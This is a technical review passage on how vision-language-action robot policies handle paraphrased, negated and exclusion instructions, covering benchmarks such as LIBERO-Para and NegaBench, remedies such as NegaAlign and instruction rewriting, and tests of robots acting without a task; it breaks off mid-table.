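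A policy could achieve the same tolerance by ignoring the instruction. The wrong-instruction probe is evidence against this, because the trained OpenVLA's reliance on the instruction stayed at 97% on LIBERO-Spatial. But the probe swaps in a completely different training sentence, so it can't show whether the policy has started to ignore smaller changes in meaning. The author who checked the paraphrases by hand judged that some of them changed the task. The control lost 40.2 points on these and 25.9 on the faithful ones, whereas the policy trained on paraphrases lost only 1.9 points on the task-changing ones. That policy may have learned to disregard real differences, or the author may have judged the spatial descriptions too strictly, and the data don't show which.

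### Why paraphrase training sometimes helps less

Arora and colleagues gave SmolVLA similar training, with 3,000 LoRA steps on LIBERO-Goal and more than 100 paraphrases per task. Its success rate on a sample of 200 LIBERO-Para sentences rose from 8% to 36.5%, but its success rate on canonical instructions fell from 83% to 67%. The gains were uneven across tasks. The policy succeeded on 18 of 20 paraphrases of "turn on the stove" but on only 2 of 20 for putting the cream cheese in the bowl.

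LIBERO-Para is a harder test because most of its sentences rename an object, but renaming cannot be the whole explanation. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested simple rewordings such as "grasp the can" and "get the can" in simulation. None of the test sentences appeared in training. The policies marked with a plus were trained with the paper's own method, without any paraphrases.

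| Policy | Trained on paraphrases | Picking up a can: original, reworded | Moving one object near another: original, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No | 36.7%, 12.1% | 60.0%, 42.1% |
| OpenVLA | Yes | 30.6%, 38.9% | 56.5%, 50.0% |
| OpenVLA+ | No | 90.3%, 84.5% | 77.6%, 78.2% |
| π0 | Yes | 84.3%, 42.2% | 78.5%, 58.2% |
| π0+ | No | 83.4%, 55.4% | 84.7%, 63.3% |

π0 lost half of its success at picking up a can even though it had trained on other paraphrases. OpenVLA+ lost only 5.8 points without such training. Its method tries to protect what the backbone learned from the internet. It keeps a frozen copy of a vision encoder beside a trainable one, writes actions as ordinary digits instead of repurposed tokens, and mixes questions about images into the robot data.

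This is evidence that varied robot instructions are not the only way to make a policy tolerate rewording. It is harder to say how much of the tolerance comes from better use of language, because OpenVLA+ is a far more capable policy in general and the comparison includes no wrong instructions. Protecting the pretrained features is also not enough by itself, since π0+ still lost 28 and 21 points with the same method.

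The π0 that Watts and Cui studied had also trained on rephrasings. They measured a 20% relative gain in success on naturally worded requests from this training, but single-word edits still changed success by up to 61 points. Their test tasks included objects whose names never occur in the BRIDGE training language. OpenVLA, by contrast, had trained on about twenty paraphrases of each task it was tested on. Paraphrase training can evidently make a policy tolerate rewording within a small set of tasks without teaching it to interpret new wording in general.

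*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* combines paraphrase training with a correction while the robot is running. The policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without, and the correction enlarges the difference:

steered prediction = s(o, ∅) + γ [ s(o, ℓ) − s(o, ∅) ].

Here s is the policy's output, ∅ is a blank instruction, and γ is a number above 1. Across five kinds of rewording on LIBERO-Goal, paraphrase training alone raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 66.8% but left π0.5 at 75.6%. Adding the correction lowered π0's average slightly, to 65.5%, and raised π0.5's to 78.7%. The correction requires a second prediction at every step, and on its own it lowered π0's success with canonical instructions from 94.2% to 90.7%.

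Part of the method's benefit is unrelated to language. With a blank instruction, π0's average success across the LIBERO suites rose from 25% to 70%. It reached 98.8% on LIBERO-Object but stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, on LIBERO-Goal. The formula can't explain the rise, because the bracket is zero when the instruction is blank, so the training must have improved the policy's ability to act on the scene alone. Success on the request "do something" also rose, from 26% to 65%, although the paper warns that the robot may hesitate when a request is that vague.

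### Rewriting the request before the robot moves

Watts and Cui leave the policy unchanged and adapt the request to it:

1. They collected 5,453 pairs of a task and a phrase and scored each one. For eight simulated tasks, the score was the success rate over 36 trials. For 208 tasks with real-robot recordings but no simulation, they measured how closely the policy's gripper commands matched the demonstrator's. This substitute score had a correlation of 0.54 with success where they could check it.
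2. A language model condensed the scores into 10 to 20 written rules. One rule keeps "plate" and forbids "dish", and another changes "onto" to "on".
3. When a new request arrives, a second language model rewrites it once according to the rules, and the policy receives the result. The rewriting takes between about 4 and 20 seconds, depending on the model.

The rewriting rules were tested with π0 on twelve simulated tasks that had not been used to develop them. Some requests came from a language model, and 363 came from a survey in which people watched a video of the task and described it in their own words. Without rewriting, the success rate was between 23% and 26%. The best rules raised it by only 4 to 6.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 16% to 27%.

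Watts and Cui tested what the rules contributed by having the same models rewrite the requests with a single generic guideline instead. This did not help with deliberately convoluted requests, so the rules account for the gain there. For requests that people wrote, it achieved roughly half of the gain or more, depending on the model. Rewriting with the generic guideline also lowered success on the canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, although there were only twelve of them.

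A rewording rule that helps on one task can hurt on another. For example, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raises success on one task and lowers it on another. Adding a colour tends to help π0 when the object's name is missing from the training vocabulary, as with "black keyboard" (a gain of 42 points), and to hurt when the name is familiar, as with "yellow plate" (a loss of 22 points). For π0.5 on LIBERO, adding a colour only ever lowered success. When Watts and Cui asked for rules that would hold on every LIBERO task, the resulting rules changed few instructions and did not raise success. They got useful rules only when they asked for ones that help on average.

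On LIBERO tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, the rules raised average success from 93.6% to 97.8%. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" gave the largest improvement per phrase, 45 points, but only about 9 of the 200 test phrases used those words. On tasks outside the fine-tuning data, the rules changed nothing.

These gains support the view that π0 and π0.5 have some skills that unfamiliar words fail to trigger. Rewriting the instructions doesn't improve either policy's own handling of language, because the rewriting model replaces "burner" with the familiar word "stove" before the policy receives the instruction.

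Checking candidate actions at every step takes more computation and did worse in the same experiments. A method called CoVer generates eight rephrasings and five actions for each, then uses a separately trained network to choose among the 40 combinations. Its success rate on the convoluted requests was 21.6%, compared with 24.5% when π0 received the requests unchanged. On the canonical instructions, CoVer reached 26.4%, compared with 36.1% for π0 alone.

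### Separating language from control

CoBoVLA, the policy that Arora and colleagues introduced in November 2026, restricts the words to one small part of the system. Yin and Zhang's separate text encoder still passes detailed features of the sentence to the action network. CoBoVLA passes on only a short code:

1. A text encoder turns each step of the instruction into a step code of six numbers, each between 0 and 31. Arora and colleagues first trained a codebook on pairs of paraphrases, so that two sentences with the same meaning would receive the same code.
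2. A planner takes the step code, the camera images and the robot's state, and predicts the next three segments of the movement. Each segment has its own motion code, for example for descending with an open gripper.
3. An actor turns the motion codes, the images and the robot's state into motor commands.

The motion codes come from cutting the demonstrations into segments, without manual labeling, so that the whole description takes as few bits as possible. Many short segments require many codes, while a few long ones reproduce the movement less accurately. One of the codes closes the gripper in 91% of the segments where it occurs.

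The whole system has 250 million parameters. It succeeded in 91.4% of trials with canonical instructions on LIBERO-Goal and 81.1% with paraphrased ones on LIBERO-Para, a drop of 10.3 points. Arora and colleagues call 81.1% the highest reported result, but *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lists 82.2% for UnifoLM-VLA-0.

Two paraphrases with the same step code give the planner and the actor the same input, so wording can affect behavior only through the text encoder. Paraphrased instructions succeeded in 91.0% of trials when the code was correct, almost the same as canonical instructions, but in only 27.2% when it was wrong. When Arora and colleagues replaced the outcomes of all the wrongly coded trials with those of canonical trials that had the same task and starting position, the overall success rate rose to 91.3%. Nearly all of the drop in success from paraphrasing therefore comes from the encoder.

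Three tasks account for 62% of the coding errors. Two involve putting something on top of the cabinet, which the paraphrases often call a "sideboard", "hutch" or "cupboard". The third is opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside. Renamed objects are therefore still difficult even for a text encoder trained on thousands of paraphrases.

On the 200 LIBERO-Para sentences used for SmolVLA, CoBoVLA scored 78.5%, while SmolVLA scored 36.5% after paraphrase training. The comparison favours separation but doesn't isolate its effect, because CoBoVLA also trained on a wider range of sentences. Both systems drew on the same collection of 27,222 paraphrases, but SmolVLA could use only those that matched its ten demonstrated tasks. CoBoVLA's encoder can train on text without demonstrations, so it also learned from sentences about 30 other LIBERO tasks and 191 invented ones.

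To test whether the codes need to be discrete, Arora and colleagues also trained a planner on the continuous values that the encoder produces before the system rounds them to codes. Success on the paraphrases fell from 77% to 65.5%, but success with canonical instructions fell by nearly as much, from 93% to 82%. Discrete codes appear to help the planner in general, not specifically with new wording. Each planner came from a single training run.

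### Understanding or better classification?

LIBERO-Para contains 4,092 sentences but only ten goals, so an encoder can do well by sorting each sentence into one of ten groups, and the rest of the system can treat the group as a task number. Arora and colleagues cite a policy with half a million parameters that scores 95.8% on LIBERO using a table of 40 task numbers instead of language.

Matching a reworded instruction to its task may not require much knowledge of language. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tested a program that compares three-letter sequences and picks the most similar canonical instruction. On the paper's own LIBERO-Goal paraphrases, it found the correct task 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of rewording. On LIBERO-Spatial sentences with a new structure, it was right only 76% of the time, because those tasks differ in where the bowl stands. LIBERO-Para's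 renamed objects would probably be harder for such a program. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the obvious alternative to CoBoVLA, which is to find the nearest canonical instruction and give it to a strong existing policy.

CoBoVLA's codes contain some structure that a plain task number would lack. Five of the six numbers represent the goal and the fourth represents the object:

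| Canonical instruction | Step code |
|---|---|
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 16 16 16 **27** 16 16 |
| Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 16 16 16 **17** 16 16 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 13 13 13 **27** 13 13 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 13 13 13 **17** 13 13 |
| Turn on the stove | 12 12 12 **27** 12 12 |
| Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 30 30 30 **27** 30 30 |

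The numbers distinguish the ten tasks without giving each object and place a consistent symbol. In the first two rows, 16 seems to mean "on top of the cabinet", 27 "bowl" and 17 "wine bottle". But 27 also appears when the object is a stove or a drawer, and 13 stands for both the plate and the rack.

Two-step requests provide the best evidence that the encoder does more than choose one of ten tasks. CoBoVLA's training included no demonstrations of two tasks in a row, and the two-step sentences used to train its encoder excluded the 16 pairs in the test. The encoder still produced both codes in the right order for 138 of 160 requests, including some that mentioned the second step first. The robot completed both steps in 78 trials. Many failures came from the movements, as when the arm opened a drawer and then pushed it shut on the way to the bowl. The encoder can evidently divide a sentence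 and put its parts in order, but each part had to match one of the ten known tasks.

A more decisive test would use an eleventh goal made from familiar parts, such as "put the wine bottle on the stove". If the codes worked like words, the encoder should combine 17, the code for the wine bottle, with 29, the code for placing something on the stove, and the planner should carry out the combination. The robot trials covered only the ten known goals, singly or in pairs. For those goals, CoBoVLA classifies sentences much better than SmolVLA, which is useful for a robot with a fixed list of tasks. The fact that it tolerates paraphrases does not show that it could work out a goal outside that list.

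## Instructions that exclude an object or a place

Unlike a paraphrase, an exclusion can change the goal of an instruction. For example, "pick up the drink that is red" and "pick up the drink that is not red" differ by one word but refer to different drinks.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, define success on such instructions formally. Let τ be what the robot does during a trial and ℓ the instruction. G(τ, ℓ) is 1 if the robot completes the task, and C(τ, ℓ) is 1 if it respects the constraint. The valid trials are

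{ τ : G(τ, ℓ) = 1 and C(τ, ℓ) = 1 }.

A robot told to put any food except the chips on a plate fails if it serves the chips or serves nothing. A prohibition alone only requires the robot to avoid something, which it could do by staying still. However, the six policies that Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* moved even when the only instruction was to stay still if no task was given.

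In October 2026, Li and colleagues introduced NegaBench, a simulated benchmark built on RoboTwin 2.0 to test exclusions. It has ten scenarios, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. The last column below shows how often a robot would comply if it chose at random among the options in the scene and always carried out the movement correctly.

| What the instruction excludes | Example | What the robot may do | Random choice |
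|---|---|---|---|
| An object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | Serve the fries or the hamburger | 50% and 67% |
| An attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | Take the green drink | 50% |
| A comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | Take the farthest cup | 50% |
| A destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | Put it on the plate | 50% |
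| Several things at once | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | Take the small black one | 25% |

The percentages follow from the benchmark's 25 affirmative instructions (those without a negation), which imply two options in seven scenarios, three in one and four in the other two. If a scene held more objects, a random choice would generally comply more often.

### Why exclusion exposes keyword triggering

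In "pick up one fruit but not the apple and put it into the box", the only fruit named is the one excluded, so a policy that only matches keywords will probably pick up the apple. Excluding a destination is even harder, because the tomato instruction in the table contains almost every word of the training instruction "pick up the tomato and place it into the box".

NegaBench pairs each exclusion with affirmative instructions for the same scene, and the pair is more informative than either half. Suppose that a scene offers two options. Let p be the probability that the robot selects the option named in the sentence, and m the probability that it completes the movement for whichever option it selects. Then

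affirmative success = m · p,

negated success, if the policy overlooks "not" = m · (1 − p).

A policy that chooses at random scores m/2 on both affirmative and negated instructions. A policy that ignores the instruction and always makes the same choice in a given scene also averages m/2 on the affirmative instructions, because it gets one of the two right. High affirmative success therefore rules out a policy that ignores the instruction, and negated success far below m/2 rules out random choice. Together, these results suggest keyword triggering, unless the robot stalls when it receives an unfamiliar sentence.

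### Far below chance

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T, π0 and π0.5 on 1,560 affirmative demonstrations and ran 100 trials for each instruction. The table gives success on affirmative instructions, then on negated ones.

| Exclusion | GR00T | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 60.1%, 1.3% | 30.8%, 14.8% | 91.6%, 3.5% |
| Attribute | 63.8%, 0% | 58.5%, 44.0% | 88.0%, 0.5% |
| Comparison | 70.0%, 4.0% | 75.5%, 18.0% | 89.0%, 7.0% |
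| Destination | 75.0%, 0% | 96.3%, 0% | 96.0%, 0% |
| Several at once | 86.6%, 0% | 80.0%, 0.3% | 99.3%, 2.0% |
| Average | 71.1%, 1.1% | 68.2%, 15.4% | 92.8%, 2.6% |

A robot that chose at random and never failed at a movement would comply in 46.7% of trials on average. Multiplying the chance level in each scenario by the policy's success rate on affirmative instructions there accounts for failed movements, and lowers the average to about 43% for π0.5, 32% for GR00T and 30% for π0. All three policies score well below these adjusted levels. In the two destination scenarios, they failed every trial, 600 in total.

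A score below chance suggests that naming an object or place draws the robot to it, even when the instruction excludes it. A robot that stalls could also score zero, and Li and colleagues report only success rates, not how often the robot took the forbidden object. Their recordings show π0.5 taking it in all five kinds of exclusion, but those are selected examples. Unfamiliar wording alone seems unlikely to explain the low scores, since π0.5 lost 26 points on LIBERO-Para and 90 points on the exclusion instructions. Attraction to the named object or place is the more likely cause for π0.5 and GR00T.

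π0 looks like an exception on attributes, where it succeeded in 44% of negated trials. The two scenarios behind that average suggest otherwise. With the drinks, π0 scored 65% on affirmative instructions and 36% on the exclusion. With a full and an empty cup, it scored 52% on both. If π0 nearly always completes the movement it starts, so that m is close to 1, the formulas above predict 35% and 48% for a policy that overlooks "not". Both observed values are within sampling error of the prediction. On this reading, π0 treats "not red" as "red" but often confuses the colours, and it hardly distinguishes a full cup from an empty one. Success rates alone can't exclude a mixture in which π0 sometimes drops a drink and sometimes obeys the "not".

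π0's 14.8% on objects is close to the 17% expected from random choice, given how rarely it completes the affirmative versions. A policy's tendency to act on the wrong noun is visible only if the policy is good at following nouns.

### How NegaAlign redirects an instruction

To repair the failure, Li and colleagues developed NegaAlign, which adds small trainable layers to a VLA's backbone and leaves all the original weights frozen. Its training needs no demonstrations of negated tasks. For each exclusion, the researchers wrote down which affirmative instructions satisfy it and which one it rules out. "Place any food except the chips on the plate", for instance, permits the instructions for the fries and the hamburger and excludes the one for the chips. Training then works as follows:

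1. The program takes a moment from a demonstration of a permitted instruction, with its images and robot state.
2. The frozen original model processes that moment twice, once with the permitted instruction and once with the excluded one. The modified model processes it with the permitted instruction and with the negated one.
3. Each added layer condenses the instruction's features into two short codes, one for content and one for polarity (whether the sentence is negated). From the content code, a small network predicts the content of the permitted instruction. The polarity code sets a gate, g, between 0 and 1.
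4. The layer changes the features of each word in proportion to the gate. If hₜ is the feature of word t and Δhₜ the proposed change, the new feature is h′ₜ = hₜ + g Δhₜ. Training pushes g towards 1 for negated sentences and towards 0 for affirmative ones, which should then pass through unaltered.
5. The program finds the parts of the image whose features differ most between the permitted and the excluded instruction, typically the objects in question. It trains the added layers until the negated sentence produces the same features there as the permitted one.

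The fifth step rests on an experiment with attention, the mechanism by which one position in the network draws information from others. Li and colleagues measured how far apart the predicted actions were for a permitted and an excluded instruction, then blocked one connection at a time. The separation in the deeper layers stayed close to its normal size when the action expert could not attend to the words, but fell almost to zero when the image features could not. The words therefore affect the movement mainly by changing how the backbone represents the image. The test compared affirmative instructions, so it shows how language affects the actions in general, but not where the network loses the "not".

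The ablations on π0.5, in which Li and colleagues removed or moved one component at a time, agree with that picture.

| Version of π0.5 | Affirmative success | Negated success |
|---|---|---|
| Without NegaAlign | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| NegaAlign in the middle layers | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| In early layers | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| In late layers | 91.9% | 62.2% |
| Without the image alignment | 91.3% | 21.4% |
| With an ungated change instead of the gated layer | 40.5% | 86.7% |

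Correcting the words without aligning the image features recovers only a fifth of the trials. The version without the gate handles exclusions nearly as well as the full method, but it also alters ordinary instructions and causes more than half of those trials to fail.

### Exclusions on a real robot

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0.5 on a real arm, using five household tasks and 50 trials for each exclusion.

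| Task | Before NegaAlign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over tableware, but not the knife | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Serve meat and vegetables without mixing them | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Put clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Clear everything into the cabinet except the diamond | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the steel one | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

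Overall, the success rate on negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%, while the rate on affirmative instructions changed little, from 91.6% to 90.8%. The adapted robot still complied in 23 of 25 trials when the instruction asked for the steel bowl in the microwave, and it handed over the knife in 21 of 25 when asked, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain objects.

The diamond task provides some evidence against the idea that a single noun triggers the behaviour. Before NegaAlign, the robot succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the instruction ended with "leaving the diamond on the table", but in only 1 of 50 when it contained "except the diamond". Both instructions name the diamond and ask for the same result. The first was a training instruction, so π0.5 had learned to leave the diamond alone in response to that wording, but it had not learned to link "except" to the same behaviour.

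### Were the negated sentences new?

The NegaAlign tests used new scenes but the same negated sentences as training, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. This matches Li and colleagues' stated aim of adapting a policy to a given set of negated instructions.

Training pairs each of those sentences with a permitted instruction as the answer. A lookup table with 13 entries could do as well in simulation without any rule for "not", for example by replacing "pick up the drink that is not red" with "pick up the drink that is green". The gate only has to separate 13 known negated sentences from the affirmative ones, and it can use any word or phrase that distinguishes the two groups.

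The gain shows that the policies could already make the necessary movements, because NegaAlign does not train any part of the action expert or use recorded actions as targets. It also shows that a modest change in the backbone is enough to direct those movements to the permitted object. It is unclear whether this change gives the policies a general ability to exclude whatever an instruction rules out.

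NegaBench's scenes would allow a stricter test. The training sentences exclude the chips and the fries but never the hamburger, and they exclude the apple but never the orange. "Place any food except the hamburger on the plate" would therefore combine a familiar construction, familiar objects and familiar movements in a sentence the policy had not seen. If the policy succeeded on this instruction and on rewordings such as "anything other than", that would be evidence that the added layers have learned that "except" excludes whichever object is named after it.

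### Negated demonstrations and rewriting

Li and colleagues compared NegaAlign with a more direct remedy: recording 800 demonstrations of negated tasks and training on them together with the affirmative demonstrations. Training and testing again used the same sentences. Each cell lists success on affirmative instructions, then on negated ones.

| Policy | With negated demonstrations | With NegaAlign |
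|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 75.5%, 68.9% | 72.9%, 57.8% |
| π0 | 71.7%, 71.3% | 68.4%, 63.3% |
| π0.5 | 91.4%, 88.6% | 92.5%, 88.5% |

For π0.5, NegaAlign and training on demonstrations work almost equally well, but the demonstrations required 180 hours of training and NegaAlign required less than five. For the other two policies, the demonstrations work better. The gap is largest for GR00T when an instruction excludes several things at once, with NegaAlign reaching 47.0% and the demonstrations 92.3%.

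A third method leaves π0.5 unchanged and removes the negation before the instruction reaches it. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general vision-language model, used the camera image to rewrite each instruction as an affirmative one. Success on negated instructions rose from 2.6% to 55.7%, but success on affirmative instructions fell from 92.8% to 71.6% because the model rewrote those too.

In some rewrites, Qwen failed to resolve the exclusion. It turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", and it returned one of the dumbbell instructions word for word. In other cases it may have resolved the exclusion correctly but used wording that did not match π0.5's training instructions. For the cup that is not full, it wrote "pick the blue cup", whereas the training instruction describes the cup as empty. This second kind of error is another case of the paraphrase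 problem rather than a failure to understand negation.

Li and colleagues' result is better read as a low estimate of what direct rewriting can do, although they conclude that it is not an effective solution in this setting. On attributes, rewriting reached 94.0%, against 94.5% for NegaAlign. A larger model that knew π0.5's training instructions and left affirmative requests unchanged would avoid most of the errors in the published examples. It would still add a model call each time the policy predicts a new chunk of actions, whereas NegaAlign lengthened each prediction on the real robot by only about 13 milliseconds. However, a rewriter could handle exclusions for which nobody had prepared a training pair.

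### Grasping an object without touching one part

An instruction can also exclude part of an object, as in "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle". *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies such instructions with simulated many-fingered hands, using models that produce a single grasp from a sentence and a 3D scan of the object.

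The NegGrasp benchmark forbids only contested parts of an object, meaning parts that at least one recorded grasp touches and another avoids by more than 10 mm. Forbidding the underside of a mug would prove little, because hardly any grasp goes there, and forbidding the body of a bowl would leave no way to hold it. Every case therefore has a known solution, and a model that ignores the constraint has a real chance of violating it.

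Two existing models, DexGYS and DextER, touched the forbidden part in 55.3% and 57.9% of cases. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models may treat "do not touch the body" as an instruction to hold the body, rather than just ignoring it, because a part's name in the training data nearly always marks a place to grasp (only 5 of 49,433 instructions forbid touching a named part). Their pictures show several grasps on the forbidden part. The violation rates don't test this hypothesis, because the study doesn't report how often the same models touch the part when the instruction omits the clause. A chance level also can't be calculated for NegGrasp, as it can for NegaBench.

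The remedy keeps the negation away from the grasp generator altogether:

1. A language model splits the instruction into an affirmative request and the name of the forbidden part. A second model locates that part on the scan.
2. A new generator, trained only on affirmative instructions, starts 16 candidate grasps from random numbers and refines them in 25 steps.
3. At each step, the program estimates where the fingers will end up. If x is the current set of contact points, v their direction of change and t the progress from 0 to 1, the estimate is x + (1 − t)v.
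4. If the estimate comes within 50 mm of the forbidden part, the program works out how the grasp would develop under the instruction "grasp the mug by the handle" and pushes the candidate away from that course.
5. Twice along the way, the program discards candidates that are heading for the forbidden part and duplicates better ones. At the end it picks one grasp that keeps its distance.

| Method | Touches the forbidden part | Avoids it and grasps the right part |
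|---|---|---|
| DextER, original instruction | 57.9% | 34.1% |
| DextER, split instruction, best of 16 | 29.9% | 51.5% |
| New generator, split instruction, best of 16 | 19.6% | 58.6% |
| New generator with steering | 17.2% | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from splitting the instruction and choosing among 16 candidates, which nearly halves DextER's violations without changing the model. The steering named in the paper's title lowers the violation rate by a further 2.4 points, close to the standard deviation between repeated runs (2.3 points). The approach resembles Qwen's rewriting for π0.5. A language model interprets the "not", a geometric check enforces it, and the generator receives only affirmative sentences.

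### How much of the failure comes from the backbone?

Li and colleagues see the pretrained backbone's difficulty with negation as a key source of the problem. Vision-language models do have this difficulty, but its severity depends on the type of model.

The worst results come from CLIP and its relatives, which turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and compare them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, which includes a test where the model picks the correct caption from four. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it only described something as absent. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP tends to pick a caption such as "no tennis racket is present" when a racket is in the picture, so here too the mention of an object affects the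 model more than the "no" does.

CLIP's failure is a poor predictor of how robots will respond, because most VLA backbones, unlike CLIP, contain a full language model. LLaVA, a chatbot that can discuss pictures, also contains one. Although LLaVA uses one of CLIP's image encoders, Alhamoud and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed the CLIP models on the same questions. They suggest that its language model helps because it learned from text that contains both affirmations and negations.

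Models like LLaVA still make many mistakes with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions about images into negated ones with two possible answers, such as "Who did not write this book?" Across 20 models, accuracy fell by 29.7 points on average. The best model dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample of the negated questions. In some model families, medium-sized models did worse than small ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that overlooks "not" gets more negated questions wrong as it gets better at answering the original ones. The robot policies show the same pattern, since π0.5 is the best of the three at affirmative tasks and nearly the worst at exclusions.

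Current models still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models repeat a correct answer when the question is negated and the answer should change. On two sets of questions about images, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% and 31% of cases. Gemma 3-4B, which is about the size of π0.5, did so in 54% and 68%.

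Several experiments show that networks represent "not" internally even when their output doesn't reflect it. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of CLIP's text encoder, and it distinguished negated captions from affirmative ones with at least 99% accuracy. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the correct continuation above an incorrect one only about half the time, but adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in over 95% of cases. Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy to 64–69%. Those layers had been promoting words associated with the negated noun, such as "frog".

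Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident models had been in their original answer, the more often they repeated it when the prompt was negated. In their account, the network handles negation by suppressing the original answer, and the suppression is too weak when the network strongly favours that answer. Fine-tuning on one sentence per task makes a policy strongly favour particular movements, as OpenVLA's near-certain predictions showed. Robot training might therefore turn the backbone's moderate weakness with negation into an almost complete failure, though nobody has tested this in a policy.

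The size of the gap suggests that the backbone is only partly responsible. If it resolved half of the exclusions, its errors alone would not explain why the robot complies in only 2.6% of trials. Qwen3-VL-2B provides a rough comparison on NegaBench's sentences and images. It is smaller than π0.5 and was not trained for the task, but its rewrites led to success in more than half of the negated trials, even though π0.5 may not have recognised some of the commands. Preserving the backbone's knowledge is not enough, however. APT, a policy whose training aims to do this, reached only 8.2% on the exclusions after affirmative fine-tuning.

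CLIP also improves when a program handles the negation. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) splits each caption into what it affirms and what it denies, and uses CLIP only to measure whether the objects are present. For a caption that only denies, such as "no chair", a formula reverses CLIP's score. If e measures how strongly the image suggests a chair and c is the reference level that separates presence from absence, the caption scores 2c − e. On one NegBench test, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 82.4%, although the best version also used the competing captions to set the reference level. CLIP could evidently already recognise the objects, much as π0.5 could already carry out the permitted movements.

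Qwen is not π0.5's backbone, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the failure π0.5 inherited. Measuring this directly would mean showing each policy's backbone the NegaBench scenes, before and after robot training, and asking which object or place satisfies each of the 13 sentences.

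## Being told not to act at all

Unlike the exclusions that Li and colleagues tested, "do not pick up the cup" sets no task. What the robot should do depends on what it is doing when the person speaks:

- An idle robot with no other instruction should hold still. The sentence forbids only one action, so a robot that turned on the stove would technically obey it, but nobody asked for the stove.
- A robot busy with another task should continue and leave the cup alone. The prohibition then works like an exclusion.
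- A robot already lifting the cup should stop, then keep holding it or set it down. Letting go also ends the lifting but may break the cup.

Checking only whether the cup ends up in the gripper is therefore a poor test, because a robot that reaches for the cup and misses would pass.

### Overlooking "not" or lacking a way to refrain

A robot told "do not pick up the cup" may pick it up because the policy responds as it would to "pick up the cup". The policy could also distinguish the two instructions but still move because it was never trained to stay still. Testing it with four instructions in a scene with a cup and a spoon can separate these faults.

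| Instruction | Overlooks "not" but can hold still | Registers "not" but can't hold still | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the cup" | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup |
| "stay where you are" | Holds still | Moves | Holds still |
| "do not pick up the cup" | Lifts the cup | Does something else, such as lifting the spoon | Holds still |
| "do not forget to pick up the cup" | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup | Lifts the cup |

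The last instruction contains "not" but asks for the cup, so it exposes a policy that has merely learned to freeze at the word.

A policy that moves after every instruction and ignores the "not" would lift the cup when told not to. But it might also lift the cup because it tends to do so in this scene whatever the instruction, which can be tested by giving it an empty instruction. Suppose the robot lifts the cup in 95% of trials when told to and in 40% when the instruction is empty. If it still lifts the cup in about 95% of trials when told not to, the "not" has had no effect. A rate near 40% suggests that the sentence hardly influenced the choice of object, and a rate near zero suggests that the negation steered the robot away from the cup.

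A tester could then train the policy to hold still when told "stay where you are", keeping all prohibitions out of the training data, and test the original prohibition again. If the robot now obeys, it failed before only because it had not learned to hold still. If it holds still for rewordings such as "remain in place" but lifts the cup after the prohibition, the policy does not respond to the negation.

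No published study appears to have made this comparison with a VLA. The closest evidence comes from robots that had no task to carry out.

### What robots do without a task

Jang and colleagues trace the problem to imitation learning, in which every demonstration shows the robot carrying out a task. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot does not move. A VLA has to output an action whatever the input. It could keep the arm still by outputting zeros for the arm's movement, but its training does not teach it to do so.

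In October 2026, they reported tests of six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) on LIBERO-Goal. Two were versions of GR00T N1.7, one from Nvidia and one that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. The others were π0.5, SmolVLA, the compact VLA Evo-1, and Fast-WAM, which also predicts future video. The researchers took 20 starting states from each of the ten tasks, 200 in total, and changed only the instruction between conditions. A program checked all ten goals after each of up to 300 steps and sorted the trials into four outcomes:

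- **Completion:** the robot achieves any of the ten goals.
- **Attempt:** it achieves no goal but touches an object or fixture.
- **Non-contact motion:** it touches nothing, but its hand moves 5 cm or more.
- **Non-start:** it achieves no goal, touches nothing and keeps its hand within 5 cm of the starting position.

All six checkpoints started acting in every trial when the instruction was empty, "do something" or the nonsense string "xxx". Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested.

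| Checkpoint | Success with the original instruction | Any task completed: empty instruction | Any task completed: "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia's version) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
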